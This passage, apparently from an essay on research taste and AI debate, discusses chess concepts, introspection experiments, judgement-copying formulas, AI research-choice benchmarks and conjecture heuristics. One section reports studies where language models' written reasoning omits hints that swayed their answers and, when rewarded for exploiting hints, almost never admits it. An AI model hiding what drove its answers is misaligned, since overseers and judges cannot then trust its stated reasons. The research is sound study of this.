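| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but they call the study only a proof of concept. A cruder check is less decisive, because if improvement and decline had been equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would have been improvements about 5% of the time.

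It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may only have realised that these puzzles had strange answers and started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who constantly look for unusual ideas. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped settle the question. The researchers made this comparison with the AI learner, which improved much less when it trained on random positions.

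One puzzle shows how much words could convey. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king, so White could come out ahead by trading the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six. A novice following the rule about exchanges would never consider this trade.

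That explanation is easy to follow, and anyone with a chess program can check it. The same sacrifice loses without the pawn's advance. Schut and colleagues had much more trouble explaining what this puzzle shared with others for the same concept. They describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit many good moves. The grandmaster who studied the concept nevertheless went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two of four new ones.

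A judge needs only the reason that applies in one position to decide whether AlphaZero's move is better there. A player who wants to find such moves in new positions needs to grasp what connects the examples, and may have to learn that from the examples themselves. But the researchers used examples to avoid finding a language for the concepts, and did not compare them with written explanations. The experiment therefore shows that examples may be enough, but it does not show that written explanations would have failed.

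### Past projects as examples

A supervisor could teach research taste in a similar way, by showing students old proposals, telling them how each project turned out and then asking them to judge new ones. Debaters could also show a judge past projects. In the case of the supervisor who disliked a student's lie detector because of four earlier failures, a judge who saw those failures beside a few successful projects might notice that the lie detector resembled the failures before anyone had worked out why. The opponent could reply with similar projects that succeeded.

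Examples with reliable answers are hard to find in research. In chess, AlphaZero could supply a strong move for every puzzle, and the researchers randomly divided the puzzles between teaching and testing. Past research projects show only what happened to the directions people pursued, and a debater would choose projects that helped their side.

The grandmasters who studied these concepts were among the top 0.004% of ranked players. Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only players at the limits of human knowledge could learn the concepts, and they think other people might need a different kind of teaching. They did not test the puzzles on club players, who would be more like a judge who knows less than the debaters.

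## Jam tasters and swapped photographs: when stated reasons are not the real ones

Unlike AlphaZero, people can usually give a reason for their choices, but it may not be the real one. This is hard to prove in ordinary life because nobody else knows the real reason either. Psychologists have tested it by influencing people's choices and then asking them to explain what they chose.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

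*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

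They also discuss a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked around the room. Most people soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. One psychology professor credited a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier first gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said this had helped and the swinging cord had not.

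Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by remembering how they made it. A stocking's weave is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. Nisbett and Wilson reversed Polanyi's slogan, writing that "we sometimes tell more than we can know".

The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment in which women read a job applicant's file and then judged her. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers said how much each detail had affected their judgments, and other people, who had never seen the file, guessed how much each would. The readers seemed to know no more than these outsiders about what had influenced them. For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated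 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, their reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects but 0.89 with the outsiders' guesses.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The hidden influence was often only one of several causes, so the reasons people gave may have been partly true.

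### Explaining a choice they did not make

These experiments mostly reveal errors in a group, so nobody can say whether a particular shopper chose the stockings for their position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect such errors in individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

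People noticed at once in 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. Most people explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, confident and emotional as the explanations of real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards suggested people had missed the swap and were not too polite to mention it.

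A judge therefore can't pick out the invented reasons by listening for hesitation. But not every explanation was invented, since a few people praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face and so were still describing their original choice. The stakes were also low, and many people had only two or five seconds to look. A researcher who has spent a month choosing between two projects would surely notice if somebody swapped them. The experiment shows that people can easily produce convincing reasons for a choice they never made, but not how often they do so after thinking hard about a choice.

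### Jam and the cost of giving reasons

An invented reason does more harm if it changes the judgement itself, and Wilson and Schooler (1991) found in *Thinking too much* that this may happen. They had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams, which trained tasters had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of the students who had not analysed the jams correlated 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with only 0.11 for those who had listed reasons.

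In Wilson and Schooler's explanation, people who have to give reasons choose ones that are plausible and easy to put into words, such as that a jam is chunky or tart, even if these had little to do with their first reaction, and then adjust their opinion to fit. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that this need not make an opinion worse and might make it better informed. They still expect it to do harm, because they assume that people often form satisfactory preferences when not asked for reasons.

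In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion, as in the first experiment, and so did those who rated every feature of every course. Wilson and Schooler thought that rating so many features had made the courses seem more alike.

This seems to conflict with Kahneman's reform of the Israeli army's interviews, in which interviewers predicted better after they had rated six separate qualities. Perhaps the results differ because Kahneman chose the qualities in advance and made interviewers collect facts about each, whereas the jam tasters wrote down whatever came to mind. If so, a supervisor who has to justify a hunch on the spot is more like the jam tasters, while a reviewer who works through a well-chosen list is more like the army interviewers.

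The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks criticise the jam study in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have based their explanations on whatever they could still remember. In an early version of the study, five students explained each jam straight after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but five is too small a sample to show much. Newell and Shanks also suggest that students changed their ratings to look consistent. That seems less likely, because Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe the ratings as anonymous.

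A bigger limitation in applying the study to research taste is that its students were novices. Trained tasters have words for differences that a student can only sense, so they may be able to explain a rating without distorting it. An experienced research supervisor might be able to do the same. The study is better evidence about the supervisor's students, who may end up with worse hunches if they have to defend them too early.

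Attempts to repeat related experiments have had mixed results. In a 1990 experiment, people who described a bank robber after watching a video were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up than people who had listed US states and their capitals. Psychologists call this *verbal overshadowing*. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) repeated the experiment in many laboratories, following a plan published in advance, and found that the effect is real but its size depends heavily on timing. Describing the robber immediately after the video made people only 4% less likely to identify him, while describing him 20 minutes later made them 16% less likely.

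The bolder claim that people make better complex choices when distracted than when they deliberate has held up less well. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that people chose the best of four cars more often after solving anagrams (60%) than after thinking carefully (25%). According to Newell and Shanks, a later experiment with almost 400 people found no such advantage. Putting an impression into words can damage it, but that doesn't mean people should stop thinking about difficult choices.

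### People who knew their own reasons

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) challenges Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism about introspection. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine features such as size and nearby traffic, and then said how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two versions of the experiment, and 0.57 for choices between films.

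About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high (0.75 and 0.82) when those people were excluded. The researchers also paid other people to infer the weights from someone's choices. These observers did clearly worse than the people who had made the choices, whereas in the job applicant study, outsiders had done as well as the people who read the file. Decision scientists who heard about the experiment with homes expected an average correlation of only 0.44.

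People can therefore know a lot about why they choose. But every feature that could matter was named on the screen, and the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers, by contrast, had no reason to suspect that position mattered. Research supervisors probably face both situations. They may report accurately how much they care about cost and novelty, which appear in every proposal, but not notice that they are also influenced by a resemblance to old failures that nobody has pointed out.

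### An argument that anyone can check

Even an invented reason can be a good one. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 42 people three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

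After answering, each person read a printed argument from an earlier participant. Of the people with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one, 45% switched. Nobody with a right answer switched to a wrong one. The readers didn't need to know the writer's ability or confidence, or how the writer had first reached the answer, and they were told none of this, because they could do the sum themselves.

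In further experiments, adults and ten-year-olds solved puzzles in groups. The member with the right answer nearly always convinced the rest, even when someone else was more confident. Many of those who changed their minds then solved new puzzles of the same kind. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber told ProSocial World (2018) that people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons but much more demanding when they judge other people's. If that is right, a debate can work well even when neither side is honest about its motives.

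Unfortunately, these puzzles are about as clear-cut as a task can be. Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which arguments were most likely to matter, and they note that confident people have more influence when the question is a matter of judgement. Confidence can mislead people even on easy mathematical problems. In an earlier study that they cite, the more confident member of a pair was wrong about one such problem in 12 cases, and the pair adopted the wrong answer in seven of them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* adds that discussion helps most when people disagree but share an interest in getting the answer right. Two AI systems that are each rewarded for winning don't share that interest, so a debate between them depends more heavily on the judge.

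### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models now write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers test whether this text is *faithful*, meaning that it mentions what actually influenced the answer. As in Nisbett and Wilson's tests of people, they introduce an influence and see whether it is reported. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

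In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The exact figures depend on how the answers are scored, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

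A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress what they have recognised, though they may leave it out because final answers are shorter. Either way, a judge who reads only the case a debater presents, such as a defence of a ranking of research proposals, will miss much of what influenced it.

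Training for results can make this worse. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models in a way that encouraged them to exploit hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Debate also rewards a result, the judge's verdict, and does not reward debaters for revealing why they prefer one side.

### Separating the argument from the expert

Suppose the supervisor who disliked the lie detector had objected that an existing method did the same job with fewer resources. The student could look up that method and try it. If it worked, the student would have a good reason to drop the project, even if the supervisor's dislike really came from the four earlier failures.

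But the supervisor's record of good hunches doesn't support an argument that played no part in this hunch. Likewise, if the cheaper method turns out not to work, the student has refuted the argument but not the hunch, which is still as credible as the supervisor's record makes it. In a debate, an opponent who refuted the argument would seem to have won, and a judge could easily forget that the hunch had not been refuted.

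The reverse mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If the objection really was what bothered the supervisor, a judge who has checked it already has most of the evidence behind the hunch, and should not count the supervisor's disapproval as a further reason.

A judge who wants to use both an expert's verdict and the reasons for it should ask for the verdict first, because giving reasons may change it, as seems to have happened with the jam. The judge could also test whether a stated reason affected the verdict by changing the feature it mentions and asking again. This is difficult with a supervisor, who will remember the first version of the plan, but much easier with a language model, which can judge each version in a separate conversation with no memory of the other.

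## Admissions committees and learned models: copying a judgement without explaining it

Researchers can also study an expert's judgement without asking for reasons, by looking for a formula that reproduces the expert's past verdicts. Psychologists have done this with doctors, admissions committees and others since the 1960s, and the formulas have often predicted outcomes better than the experts they copy.

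### A weighted sum in place of a committee

In a 1971 paper, the psychologist Robyn Dawes studied how his department at the University of Oregon chose its graduate students. Committee members read each application and rated the applicant. Dawes fitted a weighted sum of only three numbers to their ratings: a score on a standard entrance test, undergraduate grades, and how selective the applicant's college was. The sum correlated 0.78 with the ratings, although the members had read the whole application.

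He then looked at how students had turned out. Professors rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". The committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with these later ones, and the weighted sum that copied the committee correlated 0.25.

Neither figure is impressive, and the comparison is a little unfair to the committee. It covers only students who were admitted, so it misses any skill the members had at rejecting hopeless applicants. The outcome used in the comparison was also just another set of opinions.

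Lewis Goldberg had found much the same in 1970 with a firmer outcome, psychiatric diagnosis. He used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who saw 11 personality questionnaire scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether the patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a separate weighted sum to each clinician's judgements. On average, the clinicians' judgements correlated 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses and the weighted sums correlated 0.31, and most of the clinicians did worse than their own formula.

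A formula that copies a person's judgements can outperform that person because it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A clinician who sees the same scores on Monday and Friday may give two different answers.

Dawes's later work suggests that the weights don't capture the expert's wisdom about what matters. In 1979 he reported that predictions using random weights, each with the right sign, correlated 0.39 on average with the Oregon students' later ratings. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48, while the weights copied from the committee had given only 0.25. The committee's most useful knowledge was apparently which facts to look at and that more of each was better, which any member could have said if asked.

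### When the copy beats the judge

The lens-model equation shows what a copy gains and loses. The name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who compared a judge to someone viewing a distant object through a lens made of cues. Ledyard Tucker gave the equation its usual form in 1964:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the outcomes, so it measures how good the judge is.
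- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts them. It is high when the cues contain a lot of information.
- Rs is the correlation between the verdicts and the weighted sum that best predicts the verdicts. It would be 1 for a judge who applied fixed weights without ever wavering.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums. It is high when the judge weighs the cues in roughly the way that the outcomes warrant.
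- C is the correlation between the errors of the two sums.

The equation follows from splitting the verdicts and the outcomes each into a part predicted by a weighted sum of the cues and a part left over. Because the leftover parts of a fitted sum are uncorrelated with the cues, the predicted part of the verdicts can correlate only with the predicted part of the outcomes, and the leftover part of the verdicts only with the leftover part of the outcomes. These two correlations give the equation's two terms.

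Suppose a committee rates an applicant higher than its usual weights would suggest, and the applicant then does better than the best formula predicts. If this happens often, C is positive, and the committee knows something useful that the formula leaves out.

A formula that copies the judge keeps the first part of each verdict and discards the leftover. Its correlation with the outcomes is G·Re. It gains accuracy by removing the judge's inconsistency but loses whatever knowledge C represents.

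If G = 0.9, Re = 0.6 and Rs = 0.8, the copy scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The judge scores 0.432 + C × 0.8 × 0.6, which is 0.48 when C is 0.1 and 0.67 when C is 0.5. The judge beats the copy only when C is above 0.225.

A high C doesn't prove tacit knowledge, though. The committee may have read a glowing letter of recommendation, which it could easily mention but which isn't among the three numbers. Or the judge may combine cues in a way that a simple sum can't represent. The neonatal nurses became alarmed when signs in the gut appeared together with signs of infection, and Militello wrote that rule down. Conversely, random variation in the verdicts lowers C, so an erratic judge may know more than C suggests.

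In a 2008 meta-analysis, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth collected lens-model results for 249 tasks from 86 articles. C was small on average, so replacing judges with formulas fitted to their own judgements usually improved accuracy. However, many such studies give people only a short list of numerical cues, so judges have little chance to use knowledge that the formula misses. A supervisor reading a student's plan has far more information, so C may not be as small there. Measuring it would require a long record of how research directions turned out.

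A weighted sum is easy to state, and someone who knows nothing about psychology can check it against old admissions files. But in 1960 Paul Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic" representations of judgement, meaning that they reproduce the verdicts without necessarily following the mental process. The formula can therefore give a checkable reason for admitting someone even if the committee never acted on that reason.

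### Learning from citations and ratings

Researchers now use language models instead of weighted sums to copy scientific judgement. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) copied the taste of research communities. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, with one paper cited much more than the other. Their model reads the titles, abstracts and dates, writes out some reasoning and picks the paper it predicts will be cited more. Training rewarded it only for correct picks.

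The best version got 82.7% of new pairs right, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted as right only if the model picked the correct paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The model did equally well on papers published after its training data ended, and it predicted which of two conference submissions had received better reviews 88.5% of the time. A version trained only on computer science improved in mathematics and physics too. The gains persisted on pairs of papers linked to the same professor, so the model had learned more than which professors and universities attract citations.

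But the model had learned what scientists cite. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure, partly because important work can go unnoticed for years. Polanyi's theory of adsorption would have looked unpromising in 1925.

The model did produce some reasons. In one example it compares a paper on a training algorithm with one on generating training data, published a week apart. It favours the algorithm on the grounds that methods for producing data change quickly, while optimisation algorithms last longer. This is sensible, and an outsider could test it by counting citations to older papers of both kinds. But the reward depended only on which paper the model chose, so training did not directly push it to give the reasons that led to its choice.

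*TIGER* copies individuals' judgements, much as Goldberg did. Two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 research ideas, and a separate model learned to predict each person's ratings. The second researcher's model predicted which of two ideas that researcher would prefer with 80% accuracy. The first researcher's model predicted the second researcher's preferences with 75% accuracy, so the two people's tastes overlapped a good deal. A model trained on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, predicted them with only 46% accuracy, slightly worse than chance.

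Each of these copies produces a score without reasons. Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the people they copied, but nobody can tell whether the same is true here, because nobody carried out the ideas to see which were good.

### Choosing experiments without copying anyone

A choice of experiment can be scored by running it, so a model's choices can be tested without comparing them to human judgements. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, asked ordinary language models, with their weights unchanged, which experiment an AI research agent should run next. The agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step. The language model compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner.

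On 20 machine-learning tasks with a day of computing time each, this raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 matches the best published result. Running every candidate and keeping the best would have given 0.748, ignoring the extra computing time. The model's choices therefore achieved about two fifths of the possible gain.

The models wrote out their reasoning, and Foster and colleagues checked which kinds of reasons accompanied correct choices in 8,715 comparisons. The models chose correctly 68.3% of the time when they cited measured results from earlier attempts, and 62.4% when they didn't. When they cited five or more earlier scores, they were right 81.2% of the time. They were right slightly less often when they discussed the architecture of the candidate's neural network (64.7%) than when they didn't (67.3%).

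So the more reliable reasons were ones an outsider could look up. This doesn't prove that citing results caused the better choices, since comparisons with many relevant earlier results may be easier. The researchers also sorted the reasons by keyword search, which doesn't test whether an argument made sense.

They also tried something closer to a debate. Three AI models judged each pair separately, and their majority vote was right 68.0% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.8 read all three arguments and made the final decision, accuracy rose to 69.4%. The gain is encouraging because it suggests that the arguments contained information the votes did not. But it amounts to about 13 pairs in a test of 1,000, and Claude Opus 4.8 could also read the programs, so it may have added its own judgement.

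Small experiments helped much more than arguments. GPT-5 chose correctly 64.7% of the time by reasoning alone, and 78.5% of the time when it could first spend five minutes running cut-down versions of the two candidates. In a dispute over two experiments, a debater might do better to propose a quick test than to keep arguing. A research direction that takes years can rarely be tested in five minutes, although some of the assumptions behind it might be.

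### Taste as computing time saved

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste purely by results, without anyone having to copy or explain a judgement. The leading model used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied a lot from task to task.

The model under test never writes code. It describes each experiment in words to a second model, which runs it and reports the results. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well under this arrangement (0.84 times the expert) as when it did everything itself (0.80). A decision about what to run next can evidently be put into words that someone else can act on. Those words don't have to include the reason for the decision, because the second model needs only instructions.

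Reasons do sometimes appear in the transcripts. Jaffe and Sherburn made one version of Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results. Before an experiment, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions and listed what would make it stop early, which anyone can check afterwards. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

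The benchmark also tests a fairly modest kind of taste. An AI model reviewed 540 of the solutions that models had submitted and found that every major component was already in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' solutions. Most of them combined known methods.

### Agents that rank their own ideas

Kanke gave the agents more freedom, and they seemed worse at judging which of their ideas were good. Each agent read a recent paper, proposed five small experiments and ranked them. Its first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick.

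The agent's considered choice did about as well as the experiment it had written down first, so the result above may not show taste. The considered choice was ahead by three percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. Agents tended to write obvious experiments first. Other models' lists of obvious follow-ups included 61% of the experiments written first, compared with 35% of those written fifth.

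The agents, which had read the paper's code and searched the literature, also predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set. Kanke gave a fresh copy of the same model only the paper and the five written proposals, and it predicted the results about as well as the agents had.

So the agents seem to have had little useful knowledge that was missing from their proposals, like a judge whose C is close to zero. They had limited judgement, and any reader of the proposals had access to it. Kanke notes that the design may explain part of this result, because each proposal had to be complete enough for a different system to carry out.

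### Reading the papers is not enough

Published papers are the largest written record of research choices, and language models are trained on many of them. To test how much this training helps, Zhong and colleagues compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the following year's papers. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The agents did somewhat better at citing the same earlier work (26%).

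The agents found the right problem far more often than the right approach. For example, some large language models lose time fetching parts of themselves from slow memory. A 2026 paper retrained the model to reuse parts it had recently fetched. One agent identified the same problem but proposed leaving the model unchanged and adding a separate system to predict which parts it would need.

Although a different approach isn't necessarily worse, reviewers who didn't know which documents came from AI gave the agents' proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success and the human papers 71. Their presentation scores were much closer (58 and 63).

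One possible explanation is that papers leave out the choices that matter. They describe the approach that worked and say little about earlier attempts.

### Turning researchers' records into written advice

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, recovered some of these choices from the history of researchers' code. Programmers usually save each change with a date, so the history shows what a team did and in what order. An AI model grouped the changes in 599 projects from a leading AI conference into 13,271 research decisions, such as adding a dataset or replacing part of a method. Researchers later abandoned or replaced about a quarter of these decisions. One team replaced its method's central formula after four days and again eleven weeks later.

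To test whether anything could be learned from such records, Claude Opus 5 read 19 of these histories and wrote advice on predicting a project's next decision. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then saw the first one, two or three decisions from each of 134 other projects and predicted the next. GPT-5.6 Sol marked each prediction out of 4, giving up to two points for identifying the part of the project that changed and up to two for the kind of change. It ignored exact settings.

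| What the predictor received besides the project's own decisions | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.33 |
| Advice written from finished papers | 1.33 |
| All 19 histories | 1.34 |
| Advice written from the histories with their decisions in shuffled order | 1.35 |
| The two most relevant histories | 1.44 |
| Advice written from the histories in their real order | 1.62 |

Advice drawn from the histories helped and advice drawn from finished papers did not, so the histories contain something useful that the papers omit. Shuffling the decisions removed almost all of the benefit, so their order matters. A second AI marker, Claude Opus 5, gave higher scores throughout but also ranked the advice from ordered histories first.

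The advice also did better than the histories themselves, at least when given to a small language model. Schut and colleagues had taught grandmasters by example and left open whether written explanations would have worked too. Gong and colleagues compared written advice with examples directly.

The advice is rather ordinary. The predictor should list what the project already has, such as a method, data and a way of measuring results, and look for what is missing. If the project has data but no measure, the next step is probably to define one. If it has a method and a measure, the next step is probably to vary the method's newest setting. If no rule fits, the predictor should expect another small change to whatever the team worked on last.

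All of this describes the usual order of work, which most competent students already know. A newcomer can follow it, and anyone can check whether a project has a measure yet, but it doesn't include the knowledge that lets a supervisor tell that a student's plan will fail.

The scores are also low. The marker gave an average of 2.39 to invented decisions that were meant to be only loosely related to the real one, well above the 1.62 that the predictor earned with the best advice. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable because a project often has several reasonable next steps. When Trehan and Chopra asked ten people to choose between the direction that a paper's authors had recommended and a plausible one from another paper, only 61% of their choices matched the authors' recommendation.

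The advice ends by listing things that nobody can infer so early in a project, including exact settings, the choice of outside models, and "whether the next decision will be retained, superseded, or reverted". The last item is closest to research taste. The test gave equal credit for predicting decisions that researchers soon regretted and decisions that they kept.

The histories don't contain the researchers' reasons either. The model that read them had instructions never to invent intentions or causes. Opus 5 therefore had to work out its rules from the pattern of decisions, much as Dawes worked out his weights from the committee's ratings. Unlike Dawes, it produced a page of prose that someone can read and argue with. Gong and colleagues also trained a small model directly on the histories, which raised its score from 1.03 to 1.51 but produced no such text.

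A few examples come closer to a supervisor's judgement. Gong and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol some patterns from the histories and asked it for help with stalled projects. Without the patterns the model suggested a remedy, whereas with them it suggested a small experiment to find out which part of the method was at fault. Many supervisors would prefer the second answer. But these are selected examples, and nobody tested which suggestion worked better.

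The same records include many abandoned ideas, so they would allow a harder test. The predictor would be given two decisions from similar points in a project, one that the team kept and one that it abandoned, and would have to identify which was kept. If the written advice improved its accuracy, that would be much better evidence that taste can be written down. The test would still cover only choices within a project, because all 599 histories ended in a published paper and so include no abandoned projects.

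## Mathematicians: judging conjectures and approaches before there is a proof

Mathematicians publish *conjectures*, statements they think are true but can't yet prove. These are a fuller record of judgement than researchers' code histories. In 2026 AI systems helped settle many famous conjectures within a few months, so people can compare what mathematicians expected with what turned out to be true.

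Judging an open problem takes two intuitions, one about whether the statement is true and one about whether a particular approach will settle it. Mathematicians can have the first without the second. Most number theorists believed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, but in July 2024 Quanta Magazine wrote that they had "no idea" how to prove it. The second intuition matters more for choosing a research direction, because a true statement is a poor project for someone who can't make progress on it.

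The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the primes occur. A smooth formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. For a million it gives 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the *zeta function*. He conjectured that, apart from some obvious exceptions, all the inputs where the function equals zero lie on a single line.

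### Evidence short of proof

The mathematician George Pólya tried to write down how people judge whether an unproved conjecture is true. His *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) lists patterns of inference that make a conjecture more or less credible without proving it. In the most basic pattern, a conjecture becomes more credible when one of its consequences is found to be true, especially if that consequence had seemed unlikely. A conjecture also becomes more credible if a similar statement turns out to be true.

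Probability theory agrees with the basic pattern. If A implies B, then A can be true only when B is, so

P(A given B) = P(A) / P(B)

If a conjecture A implies B, someone who gives A a 50% chance and B a 90% chance should raise A to 56% on learning that B is true. If they had given B only a 60% chance, they should raise A to 83%. Pólya thought people could agree on the direction of such a change and still reasonably disagree about its size.

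Number theorists have several reasons for believing the Riemann hypothesis. They have often proved a result by assuming the hypothesis, then found a harder proof that didn't need it. In *Mathematicians Edge Closer to Solving a 'Million Dollar' Math Problem*, the number theorist Lola Thompson explains that this convinced many of them. André Weil also proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. And computers have checked trillions of zeros of the Riemann zeta function without finding an exception.

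Mathematicians also gave explicit reasons for doubt. Ivić (2003), in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, begins with two classical ones. In some places the zeta function only just reaches zero on the line, and a slightly smaller swing would have refuted the hypothesis. The Davenport–Heilbronn function has much the same symmetry as the zeta function but has zeros off the line. *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) answered published doubts partly with results about random matrices, whose behaviour closely resembles that of the zeros. Defenders could also point out that the Davenport–Heilbronn function, unlike the zeta function, can't be written as a product over the primes. Both sides gave arguments rather than relying on a feeling, though a judge would need some training to follow them.

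Checking many cases is weaker evidence for a conjecture than it looks. In 1919 Pólya asked whether, up to any limit, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. The claim holds for every limit from 2 to 906,150,256 and fails at the next number.

### Estimating the number of twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians believe there are infinitely many, largely because of a model that treats the primes as if they were randomly distributed.

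Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million that is about one in 14. In the 1930s Harald Cramér proposed treating each n as prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Both n and n + 2 are then prime with probability of about 1/(ln n)², and adding this up gives the expected number of twin pairs below x:

∫₂ˣ dt / (ln t)²

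For x = 1,000,000 this comes to about 6,247. The actual count is 8,169, so the estimate is nearly a quarter too low.

The mistake is the assumption of independence. If n is odd, n + 2 is certain to be odd as well. Two independent numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, whereas n and n + 2 are both odd half of the time, so the estimate needs doubling. Divisibility by 3 works against twins. Two independent numbers both avoid it with probability 4/9, but n and n + 2 both avoid it only when n leaves a remainder of 2, which happens a third of the time. The correction is 1/3 ÷ 4/9, or 3/4. In general, an odd prime p contributes

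(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

Multiplying the corrections for 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives 1.367, and including all the primes gives about 1.3203. The estimate becomes 8,248, less than 1% above the true count. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had reached the same formula by a different method in 1923.

An outsider can follow this argument and check it with a short program. A debater could also attack a careless version of it. For example, the uncorrected model predicts about 6,247 pairs of primes below a million that differ by one, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, since one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Even the better models have limits. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that Cramér's model gives wrong answers for some short stretches of numbers.

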